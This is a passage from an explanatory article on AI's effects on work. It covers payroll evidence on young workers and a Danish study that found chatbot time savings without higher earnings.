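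It is also unclear where the missing young workers have gone. The payroll study's main sample leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed their payroll provider, and it under-represents small firms. Some young people may now work for start-ups that ADP doesn't serve, and others may have moved into less exposed occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, shows that employment of home health aides has grown fastest among workers aged 22 to 25. Such a job is better than unemployment, but it isn't the route to more skilled decision-making that the strong claim describes. The records also don't follow people long enough to show whether a late start in an office career does lasting harm.

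In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Someone who finishes eight hours' work in seven and keeps working at that pace for the eighth hour produces about 14% more. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no increase in earnings, even among people who reported large gains.

The extra value could have gone to the employer as profit, to customers as lower prices or better service, to the AI company as fees, or to the worker as an easier day. Or the spare hour may have produced little that anyone would pay for. To find out which happened, researchers would need data on firms' prices and profits as well as their employees' pay. Denmark collects financial accounts from its firms and can link them to the surveys, but the accounts available when Humlum and Vestergaard did their analysis ended in 2022,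 the year ChatGPT came out.
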